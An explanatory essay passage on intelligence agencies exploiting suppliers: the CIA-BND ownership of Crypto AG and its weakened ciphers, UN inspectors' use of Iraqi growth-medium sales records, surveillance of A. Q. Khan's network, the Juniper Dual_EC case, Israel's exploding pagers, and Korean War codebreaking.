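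Jenks tried a similar idea on the mechanical CX-52. Some settings of the original machine made its wheels repeat after a short cycle, which was an obvious weakness. His version had a longer cycle, but its wheels moved in a way he could predict. Crypto AG advertised it as the more secure CX-52M, and customers ordered it in large numbers. The NSA then designed the whole cipher for the company's first electronic machine, the H-460, so that it could be broken.

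### How a shift register can give itself away

An electronic cipher machine of this kind produces a long stream of ones and zeros (bits) and adds it to the message bit by bit. The addition has no carrying, so 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 both make 0, while 0 + 1 makes 1. The recipient's machine starts from the same secret key, produces the same stream and adds it again, which restores the message. Anyone else who can work out the stream can also read the message.

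A *shift register* is a row of cells, each holding one bit, that can produce such a stream. At each step the leftmost bit leaves as output, the others move one place left, and a new bit fills the empty cell on the right. The circuit calculates the new bit from the bits that certain cells held before the move. If it only adds those bits, the register is *linear*.

Suppose a register has four cells, starts with 1000, and makes each new bit by adding its first two cells.

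| Step | Cells before the step | Output | New bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 4 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 5 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 6 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 7 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 8 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 0 |

The output is 10001001. An eavesdropper can obtain these bits by correctly guessing a small part of the message, such as a standard greeting, and adding the guess to the intercepted text. Suppose the eavesdropper also knows that the register has four cells, but not which of them the circuit adds. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for the four cells from left to right, with a value of 1 if the circuit uses that cell and 0 if it does not. Each output bit from the fifth onwards depends on the four bits before it:

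- The fifth bit is 1 and follows 1000, so 1 = *a*.
- The sixth bit is 0 and follows 0001, so 0 = *d*.
- The seventh bit is 0 and follows 0010, so 0 = *c*.
- The eighth bit is 1 and follows 0100, so 1 = *b*.

The eavesdropper now knows that the circuit adds the first two cells. The ninth bit must be the sum of the fifth and sixth, which is 1, and the rest of the stream can be calculated in the same way. With another starting pattern, each equation might contain several unknowns, but four equations would still be enough. In general, an eavesdropper can work out the circuit of a linear register with *n* cells from 2*n* bits of its output. For a register with 100 cells, that is only 200 bits, or 25 characters of eight bits each.

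Real cipher machines combined several registers and mixed their outputs in ways that simple addition cannot describe, so the short calculation above does not work on them. The NSA and the German cipher service, the ZfCh, weakened Crypto AG's designs so that the output still looked random but their codebreakers could work out the stream with enough computing power. According to Miller, this sometimes cut months of work to seconds. The BND history gives two rules for a rigged cipher: the usual statistical tests must not detect the weakness, and anyone who did find it should be able to mistake it for a design or user error.

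GEA-1, a later cipher with no known link to Crypto AG, shows how much a hidden weakness can help an eavesdropper. It protected data on early mobile networks and also used shift registers. Schneier's *Intentional Flaw in GPRS Encryption Algorithm GEA-1* reports that researchers found its 64-bit key gave only 40 bits of protection, because the registers interacted in a way that was very unlikely to arise by chance. This reduces the number of possibilities an attacker has to try by a factor of about 17 million.

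The agencies normally had to intercept a message from a Crypto AG machine and then break it, because the machines did not send their keys to the NSA. Crypto Museum knows of one exception, a voice encryptor called the CSE-280, which hid the key in the signal at the start of each transmission.

### The secret purchase

Hagelin was in his seventies by the late 1960s, and the CIA worried about what would happen if he sold the company or died. In 1967, French intelligence offered to buy the company from him jointly with the Germans. He told the CIA, and two years later West German officials invited the Americans to become partners. The CIA agreed on condition that the French stayed out.

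The West German intelligence service, the BND, bought Crypto AG on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs and passed half the shares to the CIA eight days later. Miller puts the price at about $5.75 million, and Crypto Museum at about $7 million. The shares belonged to whoever held them, so no register named the owners, and a Liechtenstein law firm helped conceal the sale. The German company Siemens advised Crypto AG on technology and was ready to pose as the owner if anybody asked. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved.

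The agencies could now choose the company's managers and approve its designs. The NSA sent experts to Crypto AG through a front company called Intercom Associates, and the American firm Motorola built NSA ciphers into some of the products. Sales rose from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975. The two agencies split any profit each year, so the governments they spied on helped pay for other intelligence operations.

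### How much the agencies read

In 1977, according to Crypto Museum, the NSA was reading about 57 percent of the cipher messages it intercepted. The agency estimated that it would have read 29 percent or less without Crypto AG. On those figures, the company accounted for about half of what the NSA could read. Miller puts the share slightly lower for parts of the 1980s, at roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

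Around 1980 the NSA was reading 96 percent of the intercepted traffic from electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced. It also read 82 percent of the traffic from Hagelin's older mechanical machines and 50 percent from the CX-52. It could read only 7 percent of the traffic from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss rival outside its control. Gretag's customers may also have been more careful, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

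The sources disagree about how many Iranian messages American agencies obtained each year. Crypto Museum says that the NSA decrypted 19,000 in 1988, or 80 to 90 percent of Iran's total traffic. Miller gives the same percentage but says that American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 messages over the whole Iran-Iraq War, which lasted about eight years. His account implies an average of about 2,400 a year.

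Many of the messages the NSA read disclosed governments' intentions. During the 1978 Camp David peace talks, the NSA monitored Egyptian President Anwar Sadat's messages to Cairo. Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, said President Carter often called to ask how Tehran was reacting to American messages. Inman said he could answer about 85 percent of the time, because both Iran and Algeria, the intermediary, used Crypto machines. In 1989 the Vatican's messages revealed that Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian leader American forces were hunting, was hiding in its embassy.

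A sale did not guarantee intelligence. Nigeria bought a large shipment of machines, but two years later its messages were still yielding nothing. A company representative went to investigate and found the machines in a warehouse in their original packaging.

The value of the intelligence in particular crises can also be hard to establish. The CIA history credits American intelligence from Crypto machines with helping Britain against Argentina in the 1982 Falklands War, but gives no details. Crypto Museum says that the NSA refused to help, and that the Dutch Navy instead shared how to read the machines' messages, which let British codebreakers read them themselves.

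Using the intelligence in public could endanger the source. After a bomb killed three people at a West Berlin disco in 1986, President Reagan said that Libya's embassy in East Berlin had reported the attack's success to Tripoli. His statement revealed that the United States had read the embassy's messages. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines, and Iranian officials questioned one of the company's salesmen.

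That risk also gave the agencies a reason not to act on what they knew. Kornbluh describes how the machines exposed messages about Operation Condor, in which South American dictatorships cooperated to abduct and kill their opponents. In September 1976 a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador, and his colleague Ronni Karpen Moffitt. The NSA later resisted requests from the FBI and the Justice Department for help investigating the murders. Miller and Kornbluh both ask whether American officials could have prevented or exposed such crimes. The decrypted messages are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back to protect Crypto AG.

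### Employees who repaired the machines

Very few of Crypto AG's employees knew who owned it. Its engineers were supposed to make strong ciphers, and several made them strong enough to threaten the operation. After the Syrian army complained about a weak cipher in the CSE-280, Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, replaced it, and the NSA suddenly could no longer read Syria's messages. In March 1977 the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, who knew about the secret owners, dismissed Frutiger. This angered the CIA and NSA, because Frutiger, now with a grievance, could do more damage outside the company than inside it. In 2020 Frutiger said instead that he had knowingly worked with the agencies and had left because of his conscience.

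In 1978, the NSA objected when Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer it considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and her colleague Jürg Spörndli tested the company's new HC-500 series, and Spörndli found that an attacker who knew just 100 characters of a message could break the cipher. Caflisch then designed another model's cipher, which the NSA feared it could not break. By the time managers noticed, the factory had put it into 50 machines. The managers sold those machines to banks, which were not intelligence targets, and restored the rigged cipher in the rest.

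The agencies decided they needed a respected expert inside the company. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, during what he thought was an ordinary job interview in Munich. He joined as a scientific adviser and met NSA and ZfCh experts every six weeks to agree on new ciphers, which he then gave to the company's engineers. His reputation made it hard for the engineers to object, and CIA historians called him the "irreplaceable man".

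### Complaints from Egypt and Argentina

Some customers found the weaknesses themselves, and each complaint made the codebreakers' work harder, even when they kept their access. By 1976 Italy and Egypt had discovered flaws in the H-460, so Crypto AG fitted each customer's machines with a new cipher, which the NSA could still break with more computing power. Egypt complained about another model in 1978. Spörndli produced a fix that the NSA could not break, but after an internal fight the company delivered the NSA's own version.

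The Argentine navy found the HC-500 weakness in June 1979 and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires, where he offered a fix designed by the NSA. After the Falklands War, the Argentines suspected that the machines had exposed their messages, and Widman went to Buenos Aires. He told them that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler, but that their main Crypto machines were unbreakable. They believed him and kept buying.

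Dissatisfied customers had few safe alternatives. According to Crypto Museum, Crypto AG had 80 to 90 percent of the world market at its height, and Western intelligence had influence over most of its competitors. When Chile threatened to buy from an American firm, Datotek, Widman replied that Datotek would not get an export licence. He was confident because the NSA had a say in approving such licences. American export controls thus protected intelligence access that depended on Chile continuing to buy from Crypto AG.

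### Hans Bühler's arrest

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, on charges that included spying and bribery. He knew nothing about the company's owners. Iran released him after more than nine months in return for $1 million, which the BND secretly provided after the White House refused to let the CIA pay half.

Miller presents Bühler's arrest as Iran finally acting on its suspicions about the machines. Crypto Museum reports that the CIA instead thought Iran had probably seized him as a bargaining chip, because Switzerland had recently arrested an Iranian in connection with the murder of a former prime minister. The Iranian charges did not mention rigged equipment, and Iran started buying from Crypto AG again almost immediately. Both facts make the CIA's explanation more likely.

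The arrest did much more damage in Europe. Bühler came home traumatised and suspicious, and after the company dismissed him, he told journalists that German and American intelligence had backdoors in its products. At least six countries cancelled or suspended contracts, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. The BND decided to leave because it was already uneasy about American spying on allies and now faced putting new money into the company. The CIA bought its share for about $17 million and became sole owner on 30 June 1994.

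The operation survived for more than two decades after that, although *The Baltimore Sun* exposed part of it in 1995. Crypto AG's managers denied the story, and many governments never replaced their machines. But by the mid-1990s the company had stopped making money and relied on American funds to stay in business. Some countries, including Iraq, had switched to equipment they made themselves, and good encryption software was becoming cheap and widely available. The owners sold the company's assets in 2018. The journalists published the leaked histories' findings in February 2020.

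### The cost to Switzerland and to allies

Customers trusted Crypto AG partly because Switzerland was neutral. Swiss authorities had several chances to uncover the operation. In 1977, according to GPDel, the company's former head of development told the federal police that American and German intelligence owned it and were ordering weaknesses in exported machines. In 1982, army specialists finally obtained a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. They found that its circuits did not match the user documentation, but could neither prove nor rule out tampering. In 1994 the police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company, and again failed to identify the owners.

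Swiss foreign intelligence had known about Crypto AG's ownership and the weak machines since autumn 1993, but told the police that it had no evidence of foreign intelligence services behind the company. It was collecting technical details so that it could read messages encrypted on the weak machines itself, and later did so with American consent. GPDel concluded that this cooperation was legal but made the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto AG had done. It criticised the intelligence service for not informing successive defence ministers until 2019. The CIA history suggests that one minister did find out in the 1990s, but he told GPDel that he had no memory of it, and GPDel could not establish whether he had known.

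The committee believes Crypto AG always sold the Swiss government secure machines. But *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English translation with added notes, describes a second Swiss manufacturer that sold insecure equipment to Swiss federal agencies and two large companies. Swiss television later identified the manufacturer as Omnisec, which Crypto Museum lists as another company owned by Western intelligence.

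The exposure also hurt people who had nothing to do with the spying. A Swedish entrepreneur had bought Crypto AG's international business in 2018 and said he had not known about the CIA's role. The Swiss government suspended the new firm's general export licence, a step GPDel considered legally unjustified. In July 2020 the firm announced it would lay off 83 of its 85 employees.

The operation also targeted American allies. The original agreement allowed all NATO members to buy secure machines, but the NSA gradually excluded Spain, Greece, Italy, Turkey, Portugal and Belgium. The BND objected to selling rigged equipment to allies. One of its former leaders, Wolbert Smidt, complained that the Americans treated allies like Third World countries.

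The owners could not keep their access exclusive. From 1976 the intelligence services of Denmark, Sweden, West Germany, the Netherlands and France cooperated in an alliance called Maximator, which exchanged details of the weakened ciphers. Any service that knew the weakness and could intercept the messages could try to read them. A BND officer said that after the agency left its partnership with the CIA, the Americans changed some of the ciphers so that Germany could no longer break them. The CIA maintained that it continued to share the results.

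### The countries that never bought

Neither the Soviet Union nor China was ever a customer of Crypto AG. Both suspected that the company had Western connections, and both used their own ciphers, which American codebreakers had found almost impossible to break in the early 1950s. Owning the company therefore gave the United States no direct access to the messages of its two main rivals. Most of what it read came from governments less able to build good cipher machines or test the ones they bought.

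Some of Moscow's allies were less cautious. The leaked files list Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Romania as customers. According to GPDel, Warsaw Pact intelligence services also tried to obtain Crypto AG machines through intermediaries in 1988. The committee does not say why, but the services could have studied the machines for weaknesses to use against other customers.

The NSA learned about Moscow and Beijing indirectly, by reading what other governments wrote about their dealings with them. The CIA history suggests this was valuable, but there is no public figure for how much intelligence it produced. The NSA could learn only what Soviet and Chinese officials had chosen to tell a foreign government, or what that government had found out for itself.

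## What have other suppliers' records and altered products revealed or disrupted?

Few intelligence services can do what the CIA and BND did with Crypto AG and buy a company their targets trust. But governments have also learned a great deal from suppliers' ordinary sales records. In 1995, United Nations inspectors used sales records to help force Iraq to admit that it had run a biological weapons programme.

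### Iraq's missing growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its biological and chemical weapons and set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check the declarations. For four years Iraq maintained that its biological work had consisted only of some defensive research on bacteria by ten people, and inspectors had trouble disproving this. *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, reports that inspectors searched sites governments had named from intelligence, but none turned out to belong to the programme. In 1991 they took samples at Al Hakam, Iraq's main production plant, and the laboratory found nothing.

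Foreign companies had largely designed and built Iraq's chemical weapons complex near Samarra, and their contractors' presence had exposed the site's purpose. So in 1988 Iraq built Al Hakam without foreign contractors and ordered equipment in other organisations' names. But it still had to import growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria.

Hospitals also use small amounts of growth medium to diagnose infections, and Iraq said that it had bought the medium for them. UNSCOM (1995) compared that explanation with the quantities:

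- An Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39,000 kg in 1988.
- By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year. The purchase would have lasted them nearly two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.
- Inspectors found about 22,000 kg still in storage, which left 39,000 − 22,000 = 17,000 kg missing.
- If the hospitals had met all their needs from the missing stock between 1988 and 1994, they would have used at most 7 × 200 = 1,400 kg. That leaves at least 15,600 kg without an explanation.

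The packaging was wrong for hospitals too. Diagnostic laboratories normally buy medium in packages of a kilogram or less, because it spoils quickly once open, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. Iraq said it had sent the missing drums to hospitals outside Baghdad and that rioters had destroyed them, along with the paperwork, after the war. But it had not sent those hospitals replacements, although tons of the same medium were in storage. Iraqi officials also produced delivery documents, then admitted that they had "recreated" them.

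UN weapons inspectors in Iraq got some of their best information from the sellers. More than 200 foreign suppliers had contributed to Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, many without knowing what the goods were for. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* describes how inspectors traced one supplier from the original packaging of materials found in Iraq. The supplier told them which types of medium it had sold and how much. Iraqi officials did not know exactly which suppliers had talked to the inspectors, and in many cases they named others that the inspectors had never heard of.

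In December 1994 the inspectors also asked several governments for sales data. The news agency JTA relayed a report that Israel had responded with copies of documents showing that a British company, Oxoid, had sold Iraq 10 tons. UNMOVIC's published account omits suppliers' names, so it does not confirm that figure.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme and produced two agents in large quantities. Sales data had helped to expose the production. UNMOVIC credits the admission to pressure from inspectors, who had been investigating the missing medium among other things. Iraq also wanted relief from sanctions, and in May it had offered to discuss its biological work if UNSCOM closed the chemical and missile files. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) recounts that Iraq kept denying it had put the agents into weapons, and did not admit it until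 17 August. The admission came ten days after Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the programme, defected to Jordan.

The inspectors' subtraction, which is also the idea behind chip accounting, works only if the customer explains what it did with the goods. The Security Council required Iraq to explain, but an ordinary exporter has no such power over a buyer. A customer who knows what the inspectors are counting can also invent figures that fit. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq did this in July 1995, when Iraq submitted new accounts of how much agent it had made and medium it had used.

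A shortfall also does not prove that the customer still has a weapon. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq had left about 650 kg of imported growth medium out of its latest declaration. According to the text in The Independent, he said this was enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Two years later UNMOVIC reported that Iraq appeared to have destroyed all its bulk agent in 1991, and that inspectors had found no evidence of biological weapons work after that year.

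### Watching A. Q. Khan's nuclear network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company. He took home copies of its designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, and used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The network he built to buy parts for Pakistan began supplying Iran in 1987, and in 1997 Khan agreed to sell Libya a complete bomb-making factory for about $100 million.

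American and British intelligence found Khan's laboratory in Pakistan very hard to penetrate. But to fill the Libyan order, he arranged production in countries such as Malaysia, where his communications were easier to intercept. The Los Angeles Times article *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005) used interviews and a British government inquiry to reconstruct what the agencies learned. By April 2000 they knew that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. Five months later they learned that Khan's network was mass-producing centrifuge parts. By March 2002 they had concluded that it was operating from Dubai and had factories in Malaysia.

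George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said in a 2004 speech quoted by The Washington Times (2004) that the agencies had identified the front companies, finances and manufacturing plants of Khan's network on three continents. He later told another audience, "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms." The agencies may also have had a human source, but accounts disagree about who it was. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on weapons policy, repeats the journalist Ron Suskind's claim that the CIA recruited Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked with the Malaysian factory. A Libyan source quoted in Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* instead pointed to Khan's trusted aide, B. S. A. Tahir.

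In August 2003 British intelligence received a tip about a shipment from Malaysia to Libya. American satellites tracked it, and in October American and Italian authorities diverted the ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port. The Washington Times (2010) reported that it was carrying components for about 1,000 centrifuges. On 19 December Libya announced it would give up its weapons programmes, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February.

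American officials said the seizure had finally persuaded the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi. It was probably not the only reason, since Gaddafi's son had approached British intelligence about a deal in March, seven months before the seizure and the month the United States invaded Iraq.

By then Libya had received much more than the agencies had intercepted. In 2004 American, British and international teams went there to dismantle 500 tons of nuclear equipment from Khan's network. The Libyans also handed over plans for a warhead that China had tested in 1966, with about 100 production drawings and hundreds of pages of notes. They said Khan had delivered the plans in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after the agencies had identified Libya as a suspected customer. John Wolf, a State Department official at the time, was unsure whether the Americans or British had known about the plans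 before Libya decided to disarm. If neither had, the agencies had missed the most dangerous known part of the sale despite their access to Khan's network.

Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official until August 2001, said the United States could have stopped the network "as we knew it" at any time. Officials chose to wait because they hoped to learn enough to destroy all of it. George Perkovich, a nonproliferation expert, replied that he could not see what they had gained, since Iran had meanwhile obtained centrifuge equipment and possibly a weapon design.

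Khan had been supplying Iran since 1987, so Perkovich's example is weaker than it looks as an argument against the monitoring that began around 2000. The CIA heard about those sales in 1989, but officials assumed Khan travelled mainly to buy things for Pakistan. His delivery of the warhead plans to Libya is better evidence of the harm done by waiting, because it happened while the agencies were watching him.

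The delay had other causes besides intelligence gathering. Washington needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan in the 1980s, and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NSA also feared that acting on what it knew would reveal how it had found out. But by the summer of 2002, more than a year before the seizure, members of the network had realised that someone was watching and had begun shredding papers and deleting emails. In 2005 investigators still could not say whether the network had sold to other customers.

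### From intercepted routers to Juniper's firewalls

Khan's customers were buying illegally, but intelligence services have also altered goods in lawful trade. An NSA document leaked by Snowden and published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014 describes how agency staff intercepted routers and servers being shipped to foreign targets, installed hidden surveillance implants, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. The manufacturer need not know about such tampering, and only the chosen customer receives an altered product. However, American firms later lost sales because of such disclosures.

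A weakness in the design, by contrast, affects every customer. The American company Juniper Networks sold NetScreen devices, which protect an organisation's network and encrypt its connections with other sites. Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders can't predict. In October 2008 Juniper released software that produced these numbers with Dual_EC, a generator designed by the NSA. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what happened next by examining dozens of versions of the software.

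Dual_EC uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve whose points can be added together by a fixed rule. Adding P to itself *s* times gives the point *s*P. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it calculates two points and takes a number from each:

- *s*Q provides the random output.
- *s*P provides the next secret number.

Suppose that someone knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. That person can multiply the output point by *d*:

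*d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P

The result gives the generator's next secret number, and from that the eavesdropper can calculate all its later output.

The same pattern appears with ordinary numbers. If Q is 5 and P is 15, then *d* is 3. A secret number of 7 gives an output of 7 × 5 = 35, and the next secret number is 7 × 15 = 105. Anyone who knows *d* can get 105 from the output, as 3 × 35. Anybody can find *d* here by dividing 15 by 5, but there is no publicly known practical way to find *d* from the points on a large elliptic curve. A person who chooses the points, however, can start with *d* and work out a matching pair.

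Juniper's devices revealed 30 of the 32 bytes that an attacker needed, leaving 65,536 possibilities to try for the other two. Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, had described the attack in 2007. After newspaper reports in 2013 strongly implied that the NSA had engineered the weakness, Juniper said that customers should be safe because it used its own Q and passed the output through a second generator. But because of a programming flaw, the second generator never ran in the default configuration, and the laboratory that certified the product did not notice. Juniper has not explained how it chose its Q, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone knew the matching *d*.

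The evidence does not show that Juniper or the NSA deliberately put a backdoor in the devices. Matthew Green, one of the researchers, called the generator only "potentially backdoored" on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015).

In 2012 intruders changed the Q in Juniper's source code. They presumably knew the *d* for the new point, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic. Anyone using the old *d* would have lost that ability. Customers could not detect the change by testing the output, because it still looked random. Juniper distributed the altered software in its official releases until December 2015. The US government was among the product's users.

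Checkoway and colleagues showed that the attack worked by buying a device, installing their own Q and decrypting its connections from recorded traffic. They could not establish who the intruders were or what the intruders had read.

The NSA calls a weakness that only it can exploit NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Juniper's experience is strong evidence against relying on that idea. The intruders needed to change only a few constants because Juniper's engineers had already made the rest of the attack possible. Adding a comparable backdoor to sound software would have required much larger changes, which someone would have been more likely to notice. Juniper's first repair just restored the old Q, and the company agreed to remove Dual_EC only after the researchers' findings reached the press.

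### Israel's exploding pagers

On 17 and 18 September 2024, thousands of pagers and walkie-talkies exploded across Lebanon. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had bought them for its members without realising the seller was Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. That November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had approved the pager operation, according to L'Orient Today.

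Most of the public detail comes from former Mossad agents who spoke to CBS News in disguise. They said work on the walkie-talkies had begun more than a decade earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that the pager plan followed in 2022, after Mossad learned that Hezbollah was buying pagers from a company in Taiwan. Mossad sold Hezbollah more than 16,000 devices through shell companies, according to JNS, a news agency that covers Israel.

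A supplier with this kind of access can use it to listen or to strike. In October 2024 *The Washington Post*, citing officials, reported that Israel had listened to Hezbollah through the walkie-talkies for nine years. But one of the former agents described the walkie-talkie to CBS News as "a weapon, just like a bullet or a missile". A listening device can produce intelligence for as long as the enemy trusts it, as Crypto AG's machines did for decades, but an attack ends that trust at once. As one agent said, "We can't use the pagers again because we already did that."

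The choice between collecting intelligence and attacking depends partly on how long the alterations are likely to stay secret. If Hezbollah had discovered them before the attack, Israel would have lost both the intelligence and the chance to attack. Hezbollah had been firing at Israel since October 2023, so disabling its members brought an immediate military benefit, but knowing its plans was also more useful than in peacetime.

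JNS reports that 32 people were killed and more than 3,000 wounded. One Jerusalem Post report describes all of the roughly 3,000 wounded as Hezbollah operatives, which is doubtful because whoever sets off thousands of devices at once cannot know who is holding or standing near each one. Some walkie-talkies went off at funerals for people the pagers had killed the day before. In another Jerusalem Post report, the agents acknowledged that they had mistakenly killed a few children.

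The agents believed that the attack had broken the morale of Hezbollah and its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, but they had an interest in saying so. Israel also killed Nasrallah in a bombing soon afterwards, so the effect of the pagers is hard to separate from that of the rest of the campaign. One agent said that people in Lebanon were afraid to turn on their air conditioners the day after the attack. If so, the attack had made people suspicious of products that Mossad had not tampered with.

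### Secrecy, duration and harm

| Case | Secrecy needed | Duration | Harm to bystanders | Risk to the supplier's own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi growth medium | Little, beyond confidentiality for sellers | Records from 1988 were still useful in 1995 | None from using the records | Embarrassment for companies that had sold to Iraq |
| Khan's network | High, to protect sources | At least three years of close watching | Nuclear technology spread to more countries | New nuclear threats to the countries doing the watching |
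| Juniper's firewalls | High, since customers would replace a product they knew was weak | Seven years, the last three with the intruders' Q | All users of the affected software were exposed | The US government used the devices |
| Hezbollah's pagers | Near total until the attack | About a decade of preparation, two days of use | Children were among the dead | Loss of the channel, and possible retaliation |

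Of the sources of access described here, only the growth-medium records remained useful after the target knew about them. Iraq could lie about what it had done with the drums, but it could not change the sellers' records of the order. The UN trade embargo of 1990 did not make those records useless, because the sellers still had information about what they had shipped two years earlier. But an embargo does stop new records from accumulating, as Iran's exclusion from SWIFT did.

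In the other cases, the governments also had less control over the harm. The agencies watching Khan did not run his business and could not choose what he sold. Juniper had shipped the same weakness to everyone, so it could not keep its own government's equipment safe from it. Mossad controlled when the devices exploded, but not where they were at the time.

Import records are also less useful if the customer stops importing. In the 1980s, export controls kept Iraq from buying large fermenters for Al Hakam, so it moved smaller ones there from a veterinary laboratory. Richard Spertzel, a former senior UN biological weapons inspector, told a US Senate subcommittee that scrutiny of imports had later pushed Iraq to make its own growth medium and equipment. Spertzel (2002) called the difficulty of obtaining supplies "a two-edged sword" because home production made evidence of cheating harder to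 find. He was wrong that Iraq was probably still running a weapons programme, but UN inspectors stationed in the country had seen Iraq developing its own medium.

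## What happened to access when customers grew suspicious or built their own technology?

Iraq turned to making its own cipher machines as well as its own growth medium. According to Crypto Museum, Crypto AG's market there had largely disappeared by about 1990 because Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production. Iraq had been one of the operation's most important targets, so this seems to support the idea that a supplier loses intelligence when a customer becomes self-reliant, though the evidence is a single remark about sales. It does not establish that the NSA stopped reading Iraqi messages, since Iraqi-designed machines could also have been weak.

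When a customer replaces a rigged machine with one it built itself, the supplier's codebreakers have to attack the new machine like any other foreign cipher. They will probably read far fewer messages, but they may still read some. According to an estimate in the leaked histories, the NSA would have read at most about half as many messages without Crypto AG.

### The Soviet cipher change of 1948

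The United States did not supply Soviet cipher machines, so it had no supplier access to lose there. But the Soviet response in 1948 shows what a capable state can do once it learns that a rival is reading its messages. After the Second World War, US Army codebreakers broke messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. *The Korean War* (Hatch and Benson, 2000) calls the resulting picture of Soviet security "remarkably complete". Then, within a few months, all these cipher systems became unreadable. *Opening the Door a Crack* (Johnson, 2001) reports that Moscow had changed its codes, operating procedures and even equipment.

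Moscow knew what to change because it had an agent among the codebreakers. William Weisband, a native Russian speaker whom the KGB had recruited in 1934, worked in the Army agency's Russian section and revealed how much the Americans could read. Hatch and Benson consider this perhaps the most significant intelligence loss in American history.

Crypto Museum adds that Moscow gave the new systems to North Korea, and that the United States could not read North Korean messages at any point in the Korean War. The NSA's historians contradict the second claim. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and *So Power Can Be Brought into Play* (Frahm, 2000) dates the first decrypted messages to 14 July. The NSA's *The Korean War* (2000) states that American codebreakers solved "virtually all" of the North Korean army's cipher systems.

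Those messages helped prevent a defeat. By August, North Korean troops had trapped General Walton Walker's forces in a small area around the port of Pusan. Late that month the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), the NSA's predecessor, decrypted orders specifying where and when North Korean units, down to individual battalions, were to attack and with which weapons. According to Johnson, the information reached Walker two days before the assault of 31 August, in time for him to move his troops.

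Crypto Museum's claim is more accurate for the later part of the war. Johnson reports that the North Korean messages stopped yielding useful intelligence in the summer of 1951, after North Korea adopted Soviet communications procedures. Hatch and Benson also describe a sharp fall in the quantity and quality of the information, but say the flow never stopped completely.

North Korea therefore made its communications harder to read by relying more on a foreign power. Johnson describes its early communications as "rudimentary", and Moscow could offer better ways to protect them. Had North Korea relied on its own methods, its messages would have been less secure.

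The Soviet cipher change also does not explain why the United States failed to foresee the invasion. AFSA had assigned one linguist and two half-time codebreakers to North Korea. When the war began, about 200 intercepted messages were still unprocessed. Two years later, analysts went through the unread material from June 1950 and found no message that would have given a warning.

### Telegrams about troops and maps

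China's military ciphers were as hard to break as the Soviet ones, but China also sent a lot of information unencrypted. An AFSA team read Chinese civil communications, which included personal telegrams and uncoded official messages. In July 1950 it reported that parts of the Chinese Fourth Field Army had moved from central China to Manchuria, near the Korean border. In November the team found an order for 30,000 maps of Korea. US Army intelligence officers calculated that this was enough for thirty divisions, which was the number China attacked with later that month.

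The warning did little good because officials in Washington and Tokyo had decided that China was bluffing, or that it was too late for China to intervene usefully. But the telegrams show that good military ciphers don't hide a large operation if the railways, map printers and soldiers' families involved use ordinary communications.

The codebreakers could also learn from messages they couldn't read by using *traffic analysis*, the study of who sends messages to whom, from where and how often. Analysts used it to work out how the Chinese forces were organised and to follow the North Korean army as it rebuilt. In late 1951 American soldiers discovered that sensors they had buried to detect approaching footsteps were also picking up enemy telephone calls through the ground. The sensors sometimes had to be within 35 yards of the enemy, and such front-line interception gave little idea of what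 Beijing was planning. Hatch and Benson cite an estimate that intelligence from the front-line listening teams stayed useful for between twenty minutes and three days.

### Turkey and Egypt look for safer machines

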